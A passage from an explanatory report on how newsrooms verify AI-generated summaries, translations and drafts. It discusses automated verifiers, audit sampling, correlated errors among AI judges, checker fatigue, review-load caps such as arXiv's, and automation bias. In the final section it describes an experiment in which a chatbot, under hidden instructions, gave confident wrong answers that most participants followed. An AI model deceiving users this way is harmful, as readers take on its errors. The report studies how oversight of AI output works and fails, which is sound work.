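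People who check systems don't need to know the background to every story, so they can come from other fields. Krizova is an intellectual-property lawyer. Fletcher was a radio reporter and producer for many years, then worked in the BBC's conversational AI team. Employers have looked for more direct experience in people who check individual items. Der Spiegel's fact-checkers often have doctorates in the subjects they cover. The Cleveland listing asked for at least five years in journalism and fluency with AI.

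Quinn has since suggested to CJR that the rewrite job could instead go to reporters straight out of college, so that they learn what makes a good story. They would see many more stories than a new reporter normally does, and would probably cost less than someone with five years' experience. Comparing quotes, names and dates with a reporter's notes requires care and time more than local knowledge, so a graduate could do it well.

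The rest of the job is harder for a beginner. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies journalism and computer science at Northwestern University, told Oremus and Nover that AI tools struggle to judge how credible a source is, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be. New graduates are likely to struggle with the same judgments, so they are a poor safeguard against those failures. They may also hesitate to tell an experienced reporter that a story has a gap.

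The job may not attract or train graduates as well as Quinn hopes, either. One recent graduate withdrew from a reporting fellowship at the paper after learning that it involved no writing. If reporters learn to find gaps in a story by writing it, correcting AI drafts may teach them less than writing their own.

A newsroom could train graduates on the desk by having them compare every checkable detail with the notes, while an experienced editor looks for missing context and decides whether the draft has the right main point. It would still have to pay for the editor's time, so hiring a graduate would save less than the difference in salary.

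## The case for automated checks first and people for the exceptions

Most of what a checker reads is fine. In the earlier example, where 10% of 200 daily AI items are faulty, checkers spend 720 of their 800 minutes on the 180 items with no mistakes. Supporters of automated checks want software to examine everything first, so that people can concentrate on the items most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the software flags 33 of the 200 items, including 16 of the 20 faulty ones, and checkers read only those 33. At four minutes each, that takes 132 minutes, less than half of one checker's day. If checkers catch 80% of the faulty items they see, about 7 faulty items reach readers, compared with 4 when checkers read everything. Checkers could use some of the saved time to read more carefully, but they would still never see the 4 faulty items that the software passed.

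The Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* argues that newsrooms often equate responsible AI with human oversight, and so overlook other ways to arrange the work. Even publishers that use automated checks tend to have a person review every item.

### The pipeline at VG and other Schibsted newsrooms

In the system that VG shares with other newsrooms, the model that checks suggested headlines and search terms rejected about one in six attempts in October 2026. People still check every suggestion that passes. Trattner describes the principle as putting the cheapest checker first and the people who are responsible for the story last.

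Schibsted applies the same rule to its other tools. Lok (2025) reports in *How Schibsted is using AI to boost efficiency for their newsrooms* that Juan Carlos Lopez Calvet, the company's director of data and AI, told a conference that it makes people accountable for anything it does with AI. In an article for OpenAI's training site, VG (2026) explains that a journalist reviews every suggestion from its Buddy Reader, a tool that comments on drafts and handles around 400 queries a week. The verifier therefore spares VG's journalists some bad suggestions, but they still have to read the rest.

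The Belgian publisher Mediahuis is testing a more automated process, Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*. In this process, AI agents choose stories from a database of sources, write them, find pictures, and run legal and factual checks. A person then reviews the finished story and publishes it. The fact-checking agent's warnings could help that person decide where to look, but because no reporter has worked on the story, the reviewer starts without the knowledge that makes checking quick at Bergens Tidende.

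VG's rejection rate doesn't show how good its verifier is. Suppose a model makes 600 attempts, of which 100 are faulty, and the verifier rejects 100, or one in six. If it rejects 90 faulty attempts and 10 sound ones, journalists receive 10 faulty suggestions among the remaining 500, or 2%. If it rejects 50 of each, they receive 50 faulty suggestions, or 10%. To find out which is happening, someone has to read a sample of what the verifier rejected and a sample of what it passed.

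The value of a verifier also depends on how common mistakes are. According to staff at Schibsted, hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI content generally but "almost never" appear in Bergens Tidende's summaries. Take a verifier that catches 80% of texts with invented content and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones:

| In 1,000 texts | Invention is common | Invention is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with invented content | 100 | 5 |
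| Correct rejections | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong rejections | 18 | 20 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 82% | 17% |

The same verifier could be useful for general AI content but mostly a nuisance for short summaries. A common fault in summaries at Bergens Tidende is that they miss what the reporter considers the main point. The verifier would do little about this, because the reporter's view may not be obvious from the article.

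### What people can see only across many outputs

Some faults, such as the BBC's example of a translation tool biased toward male pronouns, show up only across many texts. Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Suppose a tool translates Finnish texts that each mention one person of unknown sex, and uses "he" in 55% of them. A checker who reads one translation that uses "he" has no reason to object. In 100 translations, an unbiased tool would usually use "he" between 40 and 60 times, so a count of 55 could easily be chance. In 10,000, an unbiased tool would usually use it between 4,900 and 5,100 times, so a count of about 5,500 would be clear evidence of bias.

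Software can count, but a person has to decide what to count and whether a pattern is a fault. If a newsroom's AI summaries quote the government more often than the opposition, the tool may be dropping the opposition's replies, or the articles themselves may quote the government more. An editor would need to compare the summaries with the articles to find out which.

Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politikens expects this kind of review to become more necessary as AI improves, and also told the Reuters Institute that it is "a good thing to add, always". The need may grow because better models make fewer mistakes that a reader would notice in a single text, so slight tilts make up more of the remaining errors. But his argument for adding a check doesn't support dropping the reading of individual items. A count across 10,000 texts comes too late to stop a false report of a conviction from being published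 today.

### Quality scores in translation

Translation companies have more experience of letting human checkers skip items. They use quality estimation, in which software predicts how good a machine translation is from the original and the translation, without a human version for comparison. *QE4PE* (2025) describes these automatic scores as widely used in the industry to triage machine translations. A company can send only the passages with poor scores to a human editor, and set the cut-off according to its budget and how much error it can tolerate.

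*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested automated checks on translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, which few people can translate. Three AI models each translated 15,493 passages. Three other models, generally regarded as stronger, then scored a sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100, seeing only the Pali and the English. To find out whether low scores meant real errors, Metzger had AI judges label the same 3,000 translations, using a published human translation for comparison. The judges found major errors, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase, in 207 of them.

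An editor who read only the 300 translations with the worst scores, 10% of the total, would have caught about 169 of these 207 major errors (81.6%) and missed the 38 in the other 2,700. Reading 300 at random would have caught about 21. But the sample included many risky passages by design. Metzger estimates that only 2.9% of all the translations had major errors, so an editor working through the full set would find fewer major errors per hour.

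The same three models provided both the scores and the labels, which probably makes the result look better than it is. If all three misunderstood a Pali term, they could give a wrong translation a good score and label it correct, although the human translation should have prevented some of these mistakes. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations by hand, and the scores were still the best of the signals tested. A panel of models from the same class as the translators did clearly worse. This is a problem for a newsroom that already drafts with the strongest model it can get, because it can't buy a stronger one to do the checking.

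Metzger also tried a method that needs no AI judge. It combined how unusual the Pali wording was with how far a translation differed from the other two models' versions. If people read the 20% of translations that this method ranked as riskiest, they would catch an estimated 60.6% of major errors, but 76.6% of the translations they read would contain no error at all.

Scores can also help the people who do the editing. In *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, Liu, Dai and Li (2025) found that sentence-level scores significantly reduced the time student translators took to edit English–Chinese translations. Interviews for the same study suggested that inaccurate scores may get in the way. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), editors could see a score for each of several translations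 but often chose to edit a lower-ranked one. Those scores also tracked quality better for weak translation systems than for the best one, so a scoring method may need replacing as translations improve.

### Auditing what nobody reads

If people read only the flagged items, they learn nothing about mistakes in the rest, so they also need to read a random sample of the items that passed.

If 1% of passed items contain a mistake, each item in a random sample has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that 300 in a row are all sound is:

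0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A newsroom that reads 300 randomly chosen items and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so it would be about 3% for a sample of 100.

An audit like this takes little staff time. Suppose a tool produces 6,000 items in a 30-day month and the verifier passes 5,000. To check a sample of 300, staff would read ten a day, which takes 40 minutes at four minutes each. The sample has to be random, because checkers who choose for themselves may pick short or interesting items. Checkers also have to be good at finding mistakes. If they catch only 80% and find none in the sample, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.25% instead of 1%. The newsroom also needs a new sample when it changes the model, because the old one contains only the previous model's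 output.

Metzger's study shows why low-risk items need an audit. A preliminary ranking, simpler than the AI scores, put 9,295 translations in the lowest-risk fifth. In a sample of 500 from this group, 9 (1.8%) had major errors. That implies about 167 translations with major errors in the group an editor would have been most tempted to skip.

A clean sample is much less reassuring when errors are rare but serious. A limit of 1% allows up to 50 faulty items among the 5,000. Suppose one item in 2,000 falsely reports that someone was convicted of a crime. The newsroom would publish two or three of these a month, yet there would be an 86% chance that a sample of 300 contained none. To show that the rate was below one in 2,000, checkers would have to read about 6,000 items without finding a mistake, which is more than the tool passes in a month.

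The overall rate can also hide a problem with one kind of story. If 100 of the 5,000 items concern court cases, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. A newsroom that worries about wrongly reporting a conviction would do better to have a person read all 100, which takes less than seven hours a month, and use the sample for stories where a mistake would do less harm.

### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

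An automated check is useful only if the verifier catches what the drafting model got wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific peer review, suggests that AI models tend to flag the same things. The researchers collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each review the manuscripts those reviewers had seen. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

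To measure overlap, the researchers paired each criticism with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. A pair counted as a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Matches made up 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans. (A more detailed analysis in the paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

The sevenfold gap exists partly because the AI reviews were shorter. The researchers limited AI reviewers to five criticisms, and AI reviews averaged about four, while human reviews averaged about nine. Two AI reviews of four criticisms each make 16 pairs, and 21.0% of those is between three and four matches. If each criticism matches at most one other, most of each AI review has a counterpart in the other. Two human reviews of nine criticisms each make 81 pairs, and 3.1% of those is two or three matches, so just over a quarter of each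 review has a counterpart. Counted this way, AI reviewers still overlap about three times as much as humans.

Two reviewers may agree because the problem is real, so overlap is not necessarily a fault. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The study therefore supports adding one AI reviewer to a human panel more than adding a second and third.

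Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give more direct evidence that models make the same mistakes. They asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

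A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For the three frontier models, r was 0.56, which makes them worth 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli's models are older than the frontier models. The correct answer was also whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a few of the errors may be matters of opinion.

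Buying the verifier from a different company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers as between Google's own models. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The extra independence did not make up for the weaker judges.

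Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model's summary says that a man was convicted and another model flags that the case is under appeal, a person should check the article. If the second model flags nothing, both may have made the same error, so the newsroom shouldn't treat their agreement as an independent human review.

### Verifying the verifier

The obvious objection to an automated check is that someone has to check it too. If a person must review every decision it makes, the newsroom saves nothing, and if another model reviews them, that model also needs checking.

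The usual answer is to test the verifier on a limited set of examples that people have labelled. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, far too many for people, so they used GPT-5.4. They first tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches, and they used these rates to correct the results for the full set. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and to find the mistakes the judges share.

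The examples have to come from the organisation's own work. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested two translation-scoring methods on text from commercial clients, such as technical documentation and user interfaces. Both were much worse at picking the better translation on this text than on public test data. One, COMETKiwi, was not sensitive enough to errors in long numbers. It also gave 84.2 points to a translation that filled a blank with an invented word, and only 78.9 to the correct translation, which left the blank empty. Retraining on human edits narrowed the gap, but the researchers had to look for such faults before they could fix them.

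For a newsroom, the equivalent of a wrong long number might be a wrong death toll or budget figure. Ordinary software can check every number and quotation in a summary against the article, and it won't make the same mistakes as a language model. But it can't detect that "was convicted" needs a mention of the appeal. A test of the verifier should include real mistakes by the drafting model as well as seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers insert. If a verifier catches 80% of seeded errors but only half of the drafting model's own, 10 of the 20 faulty items in the daily example will pass, instead of the 4 that the seeded errors would suggest.

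Human labels are not perfect either. When two scientists in the peer-review study rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby helped lead an NRK investigation that used AI and satellite images to map the loss of nature in Europe. In *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), Kumano-Ensby said that people who checked the AI's work introduced so much noise that the team had to clean it up. Kumano-Ensby concluded that journalists have to understand the methods to check the findings. A newsroom could reduce the noise by having two people label each example separately and discuss any disagreements.

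This work is worthwhile only at high volume. If two people each label the same 300 examples, at four minutes per example, they spend 40 hours in total, and the newsroom may have to repeat some of the work after a change of model. A newsroom with 200 items a day spends 40 hours reading everything every three days. At Bergens Tidende, where both checks of all the day's short versions take about 15 to 80 minutes, 40 hours would cover at least a month of checking by the people who already know the stories.

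## Fatigue, and the case for limiting what people must check

Reporters, desk specialists and the people who audit an automated check all have to look for mistakes in text that is mostly correct. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, and two of their findings support limiting how much any one person checks. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. The other is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

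### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they started to miss them. Norman Mackworth (1948) studied this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, using a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to press a key. The test lasted two hours without a break. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each of the other three, so nearly all of the decline happened within the first hour.

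It is easier to recover from a lapse in attention when checking text than it was in Mackworth's experiment. The pointer moved on after a second, so anyone whose attention lapsed missed the jump, but a wrong date stays on the page and a checker can reread the sentence. Mackworth's percentages therefore may not apply to a verification desk, but they are still a good reason to find out whether checkers catch fewer errors in their second hour than in their first.

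Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking sooner. At the lowest rate, the volunteers typically gave up on an image in less time than they needed to find a tool.

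Serious AI errors can be just as rare. At Bergens Tidende, where the AI "almost never" invents anything, a reporter may correct clumsy grammar every week but go months without seeing an invented quote, which leaves them poorly prepared to notice one. Even a well-rested reporter might miss it. It is less clear how strong this effect is for people reading text, who can compare each sentence with a source.

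### Feeling tired and missing mistakes

Recent research on supervising AI has mostly relied on self-reports. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a "buzzing" feeling or a mental fog. The rate of fatigue was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers, ITPro reports.

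In the survey, monitoring AI seemed to cause more strain than using it, which is relevant to people who check its output. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) adds that people with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue and were more likely to make mistakes. People who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. Using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce the problem.

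These results don't establish that overseeing AI makes people miss more errors. Respondents were asked whether they had ever had this kind of fatigue, so a yes could refer to a single afternoon. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether the tool or the workload had tired them. Pressure may lead people both to use more AI and to make more mistakes. Workers can also report only the mistakes they know about, while the mistakes nobody noticed matter most to a verification desk.

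In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) measured detection directly in 36 US military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, starting at 7 am, 6 pm, about 12:30 am and 7 am the next day. Each set of images contained five objects of the main target type. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, some of them wrongly, and participants accepted or rejected each suggestion.

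Participants' average sleepiness rose from 4.0 before the first session to 8.05 before the last, on a scale from 1 to 9. Yet with the software's help they found 79% of the main targets when they were alert, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. Their average time fell from 103 minutes when alert to 73 minutes in the last session.

The software probably doesn't explain why detection held up. Alert participants did about equally well without it, but nobody worked without it at night, so the study can't separate the software's effect from that of experience. Smith and colleagues think training and practice are the likelier explanation, partly because their earlier study found that personnel kept up their performance overnight without software.

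Tiredness did affect how well participants judged their own work. On a five-point scale, their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in correct detections barely changed. Their trust in the software fell from 3.40 to 2.91 out of 7, although the software behaved the same way throughout and they kept accepting its wrong suggestions about as often. If the same happens to people who check text, desks that rely on them to say when they are unsure will get less useful answers late in a shift.

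The study offers only limited reassurance. Each session had 180 chances to find a main target (36 people with five targets each), so a drop of a few percentage points would have been hard to see. The study tested the effects of sleep loss and didn't report whether detection fell from the first half hour of a session to the last, which is what Mackworth measured. It does show that people can feel exhausted without missing more, but Mackworth's volunteers missed more after only half an hour. So how tired checkers feel is a poor guide to how many mistakes they are missing.

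Almost all the evidence from newsrooms is about how people feel. Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI product at Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff are fatigued by having to go over AI-assisted material with a "fine-tooth comb", and that they would have been comfortable publishing the same material if AI had not been involved. No newsroom appears to have published figures on how the share of errors its checkers catch changes over a shift, or after a person's fiftieth AI item of the day.

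### Scroll's limit and its labels

Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. The Reuters Institute doesn't say what the limit is or whether fewer mistakes have reached readers since.

In the earlier example, the newsroom doubled its output to 400 items a day without hiring, so its three checkers rushed and 16 faulty items a day reached readers. If it published only the 225 items a day that they can check properly, four or five faulty items would reach readers. That is about 11 fewer faulty items a day, but readers would get 175 fewer items overall. The effect of rushing in the example is hypothetical, so an editor would need to measure it before deciding whether to limit output.

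Scroll is also working on a way to make each check easier. During a fellowship at the Reuters Institute, Raghu developed the "News Atom", which labels journalism sentence by sentence to show where each statement came from, who said it and its editorial context. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, is exploring with Raghu whether this could become a shared data standard.

Such labels could save time. If a summary quotes a minister, the checker could go straight to the labelled sentence in the article instead of searching for it. Software could also use the labels to list important source sentences that the summary left out, which would help checkers catch omissions. But a journalist or a tool has to create the labels correctly, and checkers have to look at them. Krizova's remark about unopened citation snippets suggests they may not.

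No published test seems to show how much time the labels save. If they cut each check from four minutes to three, 200 items would take 600 minutes instead of 800. Two checkers can cover exactly 600 minutes a day, so the newsroom would need one fewer checker until it increased its output again.

### When the load grows faster than the desk

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that improvements like this only postpone the problem wherever AI keeps increasing the amount of text that needs review. The review load, which is the number of items times the minutes each one takes, must stay within review capacity. Naito assumes that this load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a roughly constant amount of capacity each year. The load then eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the organisation starts with.

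If capacity doesn't grow at all, the time this takes is:

years until overload = ln(starting capacity ÷ starting load) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth of load)

Doubling capacity adds ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year. At that growth rate, even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years.

The newsroom in the example starts with 800 minutes of checking a day and three checkers who can handle 900. If the load grows 30% a year, they would be overloaded in about five months. Six checkers could keep up for just over three years. The table shows what happens if the newsroom starts with three checkers and steadily adds the equivalent of one more each year.

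| Years from now | Load (minutes a day) | Capacity (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,352 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 2,285 | 2,100 |

Naito concludes that organisations should slow the growth of the checking load instead of relying on more reviewers. How well this works depends on how much spare capacity they have. Halving growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time until overload, but for the newsroom with three checkers, that only extends it from five months to ten. Doubling its staff would gain far more time. In this model, halving growth gains more time than doubling capacity only if an organisation starts with more than about 2.2 times the capacity it needs. A firm cap, which stops growth, works above or below that threshold.

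None of this is a forecast for newsrooms, because Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and the 30% is an illustration. The argument also assumes that anyone can submit material, as in patent examination, court filings and peer review. Naito says it doesn't apply to a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its own caseload. A newsroom likewise decides how many AI items to produce.

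Naito simulated a design that caps total review time and makes people who submit a lot wait longer for each extra submission. When submissions grew by 10–27% a year, this design typically delayed overload three years longer than strengthening review alone did. When they grew by 0–5% a year, it typically added no delay.

A newsroom's load can still grow quickly if managers let it. Some reporters in Cleveland now have to file four stories a day, and a company that saves time with AI may well ask for more text. Newsrooms also receive material they don't control, such as press releases and freelance pitches. But a newsroom can decide to produce less itself, so it doesn't need Naito's queues and waiting times for its own output.

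Naito also points out that the number of items is a poor measure of workload, and this does apply to newsrooms. A desk that switched from checking 50 AI summaries to checking 50 AI drafts of full stories would stay within a limit on items, but its work would multiply. Limiting the minutes spent checking avoids this problem.

### What happened when arXiv set a limit

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has exactly the open submission that Naito describes. Volunteer moderators screen what comes in. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

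Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

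arXiv had already tried narrower restrictions. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. Submissions kept rising, and Boboris describes the new limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

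arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But a limit per person can't keep the total down if more people submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by having different co-authors submit, because the limit applies only to the submitter.

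The policy might still help moderators even if the monthly total keeps growing. If the most prolific submitters take up as much time as Dietterich says, blocking their extra papers would save a disproportionate amount of work. Moderators' hours and the delay for an ordinary paper would be better measures of success than the total.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people do. A researcher whose AI tools produce a sound result every week has to wait, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. A newsroom cap will likewise keep some sound summaries or translations from ever being published. But an editor can choose to drop the least useful items, whereas arXiv's rule stops a third paper whether it comes from a careful researcher or a spammer.

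SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, limited papers by subject instead. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers on AI topics for about three months. Its director says this was to ease the pressure on moderators and allow time to write a policy (Cohen 2026). A newsroom could similarly suspend one AI use, such as court summaries, until the desk has caught up.

### Breaks, rotation, daily caps and fewer items

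Breaks have the most direct evidence. In related tests, Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline. On that schedule, a checker would work 240 minutes of an eight-hour day, so the 800 minutes of work in the example would need four people instead of three.

Rotation would take up less working time than rest because checkers could do other work in between. It might also help less, since editing another story for half an hour may not rest the attention that checking requires. Leaving checks to reporters has an advantage here because, as at Bergens Tidende, their checks can be short and scattered among other tasks. A specialist who checks drafts all day is in a position much closer to that of Mackworth's volunteers, so a dedicated desk has more reason to schedule breaks.

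Mistakes stay just as rare when checkers take breaks or rotate. Wolfe's results suggest that checkers would miss a smaller share of mistakes if more of the items they checked were faulty. Software that flags suspicious items gives them such a set. In the example from the previous section, 16 of the 33 flagged items were faulty, close to the proportion when Wolfe's volunteers missed only 7% of the tools. But only 4 of the 167 items that the software passed were faulty, so anyone auditing those would probably miss a larger share of the mistakes.

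The evidence for daily caps is indirect. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This supports protecting the time per item, which a cap does if checkers would otherwise rush. The research doesn't measure how many hours a day someone can check before they catch fewer errors, and nobody seems to have tested that for AI text.

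A newsroom could work out its own limit. Naito suggests comparing daily workload with error rates for each type of task, setting the limit below the point where errors begin to rise, and auditing it periodically with seeded errors. A desk would need roughly 250 known mistakes from early in shifts and 250 from late in them to tell whether detection had fallen from 84% to 74%, about the size of the drop Mackworth found. A small desk would have to combine several weeks of results from all its checkers. Until then, any daily limit is a guess, although a cautious guess may be better than no limit.

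Producing fewer AI items is the surest way to reduce the load, and it works regardless of how attention works. If the error rate and the detection rate stay the same, halving the number of items halves both the checking and the number of published errors. Readers do lose whatever value those items had for them, so editors could start by cutting items that few people read but that take long to check, such as summaries of complicated reports. The brain-fry survey suggests that they don't need to cut routine uses, such as transcribing a reporter's own interview, as long as checking the result is less tiring than the work it replaces.

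### Whether better models make checking easier

Naito argues that reviewers' load won't shrink by itself as AI models improve. Naito divides the work on each item into three tasks: recognising what kind of statement a passage makes, such as a fact or an opinion, because that determines how to judge it; judging the content; and acting on the result. Naito argues that a more accurate model doesn't reduce the work of recognising or acting, and that judging gets quicker mainly because reviewers check less carefully.

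This is too pessimistic for newsrooms. Acting on a patent application may mean writing a reasoned rejection, but acting on an AI summary usually means correcting it, and a better model leaves fewer corrections to make. The checker still has to read every item, though, and will miss a larger share of the errors if they become rarer. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 200 items a day, for illustration only.

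| | 10% of items faulty | 1% of items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items a day | 20 | 2 |
| Share that checkers miss | 16% | 30% |
| Faulty items published a day | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Total checking time a day | 800 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Checking time per faulty item caught | 48 minutes | 571 minutes |

Readers benefit from the better model because published errors fall by about four fifths, although they would have fallen by nine tenths if checkers had stayed as alert. The newsroom would lose this gain if it raised output to about 1,070 items a day. It would be back to 3.2 published errors, and it would need 15 checkers to give each item four minutes.

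The last row is the stronger argument for limiting what people check. With the better model, the desk reads for more than nine hours for each faulty item it catches. That much time may be justified to stop a false report of a conviction, but few editors would spend it to fix a clumsy sentence.

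## Do human checkers catch AI errors, and does training help?

The checkers in the earlier newsroom example caught 80% of mistakes. Few real desks know their own rate, because nobody counts the mistakes they miss. Researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many of them people find, which is often far fewer than 80%. Most of these experiments set harder tasks than comparing a summary with an article, so their results can't be used as the detection rate for a verification desk. They are more useful for showing what makes people check better or worse.

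Part of the problem is automation bias, which takes two forms. Checkers may miss an error because the software did not flag it, as a journalist at VG might pass a misleading headline after the verifier had let it through. They may also go along with the software when it is wrong, even with the correct information in front of them. An editor who sees that a summary and an article give different dates, and assumes without looking that the article has the typo, is making this mistake. Psychologists call the two forms errors of omission and commission. (Omission here means the checker's failure to act, not a fact missing from a summary.)

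### When people ask AI and it is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants on how readily people follow an AI's wrong answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It differs from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still decides what to do with the result.

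Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could ask a chatbot running on GPT-4o about any puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

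The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

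The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of on their own, and participants without it were wrong 54% of the time, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. The concern for a verification desk is that an AI error is hardest to catch when it matches the checker's own first guess.

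The experiments differ from checking a summary because participants were solving puzzles, weren't told to look for mistakes, and had no source to compare the answers with. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the experiments demonstrate cognitive surrender cleanly but don't map how people use AI in everyday life. Evidence from newsrooms is still anecdotal. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in the newsroom "are not thinking a lot" and want to use AI to get things done quickly.

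In one of the other two experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. This lowered everyone's accuracy, including that of people working without the chatbot, which fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Time pressure also made it harder to recover from bad advice. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Under the 30-second limit, these figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. A rushed checker may likewise sense that a sentence is wrong but replace it with another error.

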